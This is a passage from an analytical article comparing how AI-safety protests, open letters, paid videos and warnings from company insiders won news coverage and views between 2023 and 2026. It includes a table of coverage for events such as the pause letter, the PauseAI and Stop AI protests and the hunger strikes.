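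The videos have not obviously changed what people worry about most. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The Inquirer gives no date or sample size for that research, so it is unclear whether the ranking changed as the videos spread.

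### Why a view, a story and a search cannot be added together

Newsrooms produce stories, platforms record views when videos play, and people run searches to find out more. There is no fixed rate for converting one of these into another. A story may have ten readers or ten million. One person may also read a story, search for the group it names and watch two videos. The story, the search and the two views would add four to a combined total, although only one person had paid attention.

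Adding them also hides whichever measure has the smallest numbers. Suppose that one campaign gets 10 news stories, 500 extra searches and 100,000 video views, for a total of 100,510. A second campaign gets 200 stories, 5,000 searches and 90,000 views, for a total of 95,200. The first appears to have won, although the second got twenty times as many stories and ten times as many searches. (Both campaigns are invented.)

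Trazzi could report how long people spent watching his film, but news outlets rarely publish how long people spend on their articles, so minutes of attention are hard to compare. A minute spent watching a sponsored video also may not have the same effect as a minute spent reading the front page of a newspaper, particularly if the reader is a minister. Comparing stories with stories and views with views is more useful, though one kind of campaign may lead on one measure and trail on the other.

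### Protests and alternatives side by side

A dash in the table marks a missing figure, though somebody may have made the count. "Partial" marks a list of outlets that supporters or organisers compiled without claiming it was complete. The length of coverage runs to the latest known story mainly about the event.

| Event | Outlets | Most prominent known coverage | Length of coverage | Views or searches |
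|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 8, partial | American television networks, New York Times | 6 months | 614% rise in searches, unverified |
| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | — | — | — | — |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 11, partial | New York Times front page | At least 8 days | — |
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | — | — | — | — |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | — | — | — | — |
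| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Just over 8,000 views |
| ControlAI's paid collaboration, 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.6 million views |
| Sponsored SciShow episode | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.8 million views |
| PauseAI at OpenAI, February 2024 | 7 | Bloomberg | — | — |
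| Stop AI's chained doors, February 2025 | 3 | San Francisco Chronicle | 18 months, including the court case | — |
| Kaufmyn's jailing, August 2026 | 7 | Guardian, Democracy Now! | About a week | — |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | 13 | Telegraph, Sky News, Le Monde | About 3 weeks | 87,000 views of Trazzi's film |

The empty cells make it impossible to rank all the events. Hinton's departure and the summit clearly attracted at least as much attention as the hunger strikes, even where their cells are empty. Counts are more complete for small protests because the people who study them have to search for every story, whereas nobody needs to list the outlets that covered a meeting of world leaders.

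A researcher could fill the gaps fairly by running one search per event in the same archive, covering the same outlets and number of days, and removing duplicates. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 duplicates from the 15,539 articles they retrieved, although some arose because their search terms overlapped. The researcher would also need to decide whether to count stories that mention an event only in passing. Counting them would raise the totals for the letters most, because reporters have used the letters as background for years.

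### Cheap protests and famous names

Supporters of protest can fairly point out that most people can't make news with a letter. Reporters covered the pause letter partly because Musk signed it, and the extinction statement partly because Altman did. The same statement signed by 350 retired teachers probably wouldn't have reached even a local paper. PauseAI got into Politico when it was a month old, with a protest by five people holding placards. A demonstration costs about as much as a second-hand car, and a group can hold another the following month and reuse the placards.

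The ability to repeat a protest is less useful if reporters don't return, though. PauseAI held fifteen protests in its first nine months, and most of them can't be matched to a news story. Letters have the same problem to some extent, but organisers can recruit new signatories, such as a head of government or a former employee, who give reporters something new to write about.

PauseAI UK's August 2025 letter to Hassabis suggests that the two methods can overlap. The group had no famous members, but the signatures of 60 politicians helped get its complaint into TIME and Fortune. Members of a small group can therefore gain attention through better-known supporters if they are willing to write enough emails. This works best where politicians reply to their constituents.

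The protests also benefited a good deal from the letters and summits. Several reports on the hunger strikes cited the pause letter or the extinction statement as background, more than two years after their release. Both documents let reporters show quickly that others shared the strikers' fear. A protest would have been harder to take seriously if no prominent scientist had ever mentioned the danger.

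There is little sign that protests, in turn, helped open letters and statements gain coverage or signatures. The pause letter came out before PauseAI existed, so its coverage cannot have depended on the group's protests. The extinction statement appeared a week after the five-person demonstration in Brussels, but the scientists and executives who signed it had much stronger reasons to do so than that protest. Later protests may have made some politicians or researchers more willing to sign a statement, but no signatory is known to have said so.

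The letters also had favourable timing. The pause letter appeared after ChatGPT had already multiplied the amount of AI news, and the institute behind it had tens of thousands of newsletter subscribers and an established press operation. A fair comparison would compare PauseAI's protests with letters by organisations of a similar size, published in similar weeks, including the many letters that nobody covered. Because the famous letters are the ones that succeeded, comparing them with an ordinary protest exaggerates how well letters work in general.

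Sponsors of paid video can be almost certain of reaching an audience, unlike protesters, but viewers may treat the message as an advertisement, and the campaign ends when the money runs out. Opponents of AI regulation also have more money. Protests depend much less on donors, and news coverage of them suggests at least that someone outside the movement found them interesting.

### Warnings from insiders in 2026

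By 2026 some of the most effective messengers had worked at AI companies. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left Anthropic in 2022, appeared in a widely shared video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the possible threat from superhuman AI. The trailer got 5.8 million views on YouTube, about 67 times as many as Trazzi's film. Ladish has experience inside an AI company and access to other people's audiences, which most protesters lack.

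Reports of Wynd Kaufmyn's jailing mentioned a researchers' letter with more than 1,000 signatories. The pause letter had started with about as many, but the people who signed the newer letter worked for the companies whose work they were warning about. Critics had accused the executives who signed the 2023 statement of exaggerating their products' power to make themselves look important. That accusation is harder to make against employees, who have less to gain from the publicity and may be risking their careers.

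The letter may have helped Kaufmyn too. Without the researchers' warning, readers might have seen Kaufmyn only as a retired teacher who had chained a door. Kaufmyn is less likely to have drawn readers to the letter, which was already news. Still, some people who clicked on a story about a 69-year-old in jail will have learned about the letter that way.

Alarming events can also draw attention away from a protest's message. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have done so during the London march in February, and the firebombing of Altman's home did so in April. When something goes wrong, insiders have an advantage because reporters call people who can explain how the systems work. Reporters are more likely to call protesters who already have a demand that addresses what happened.
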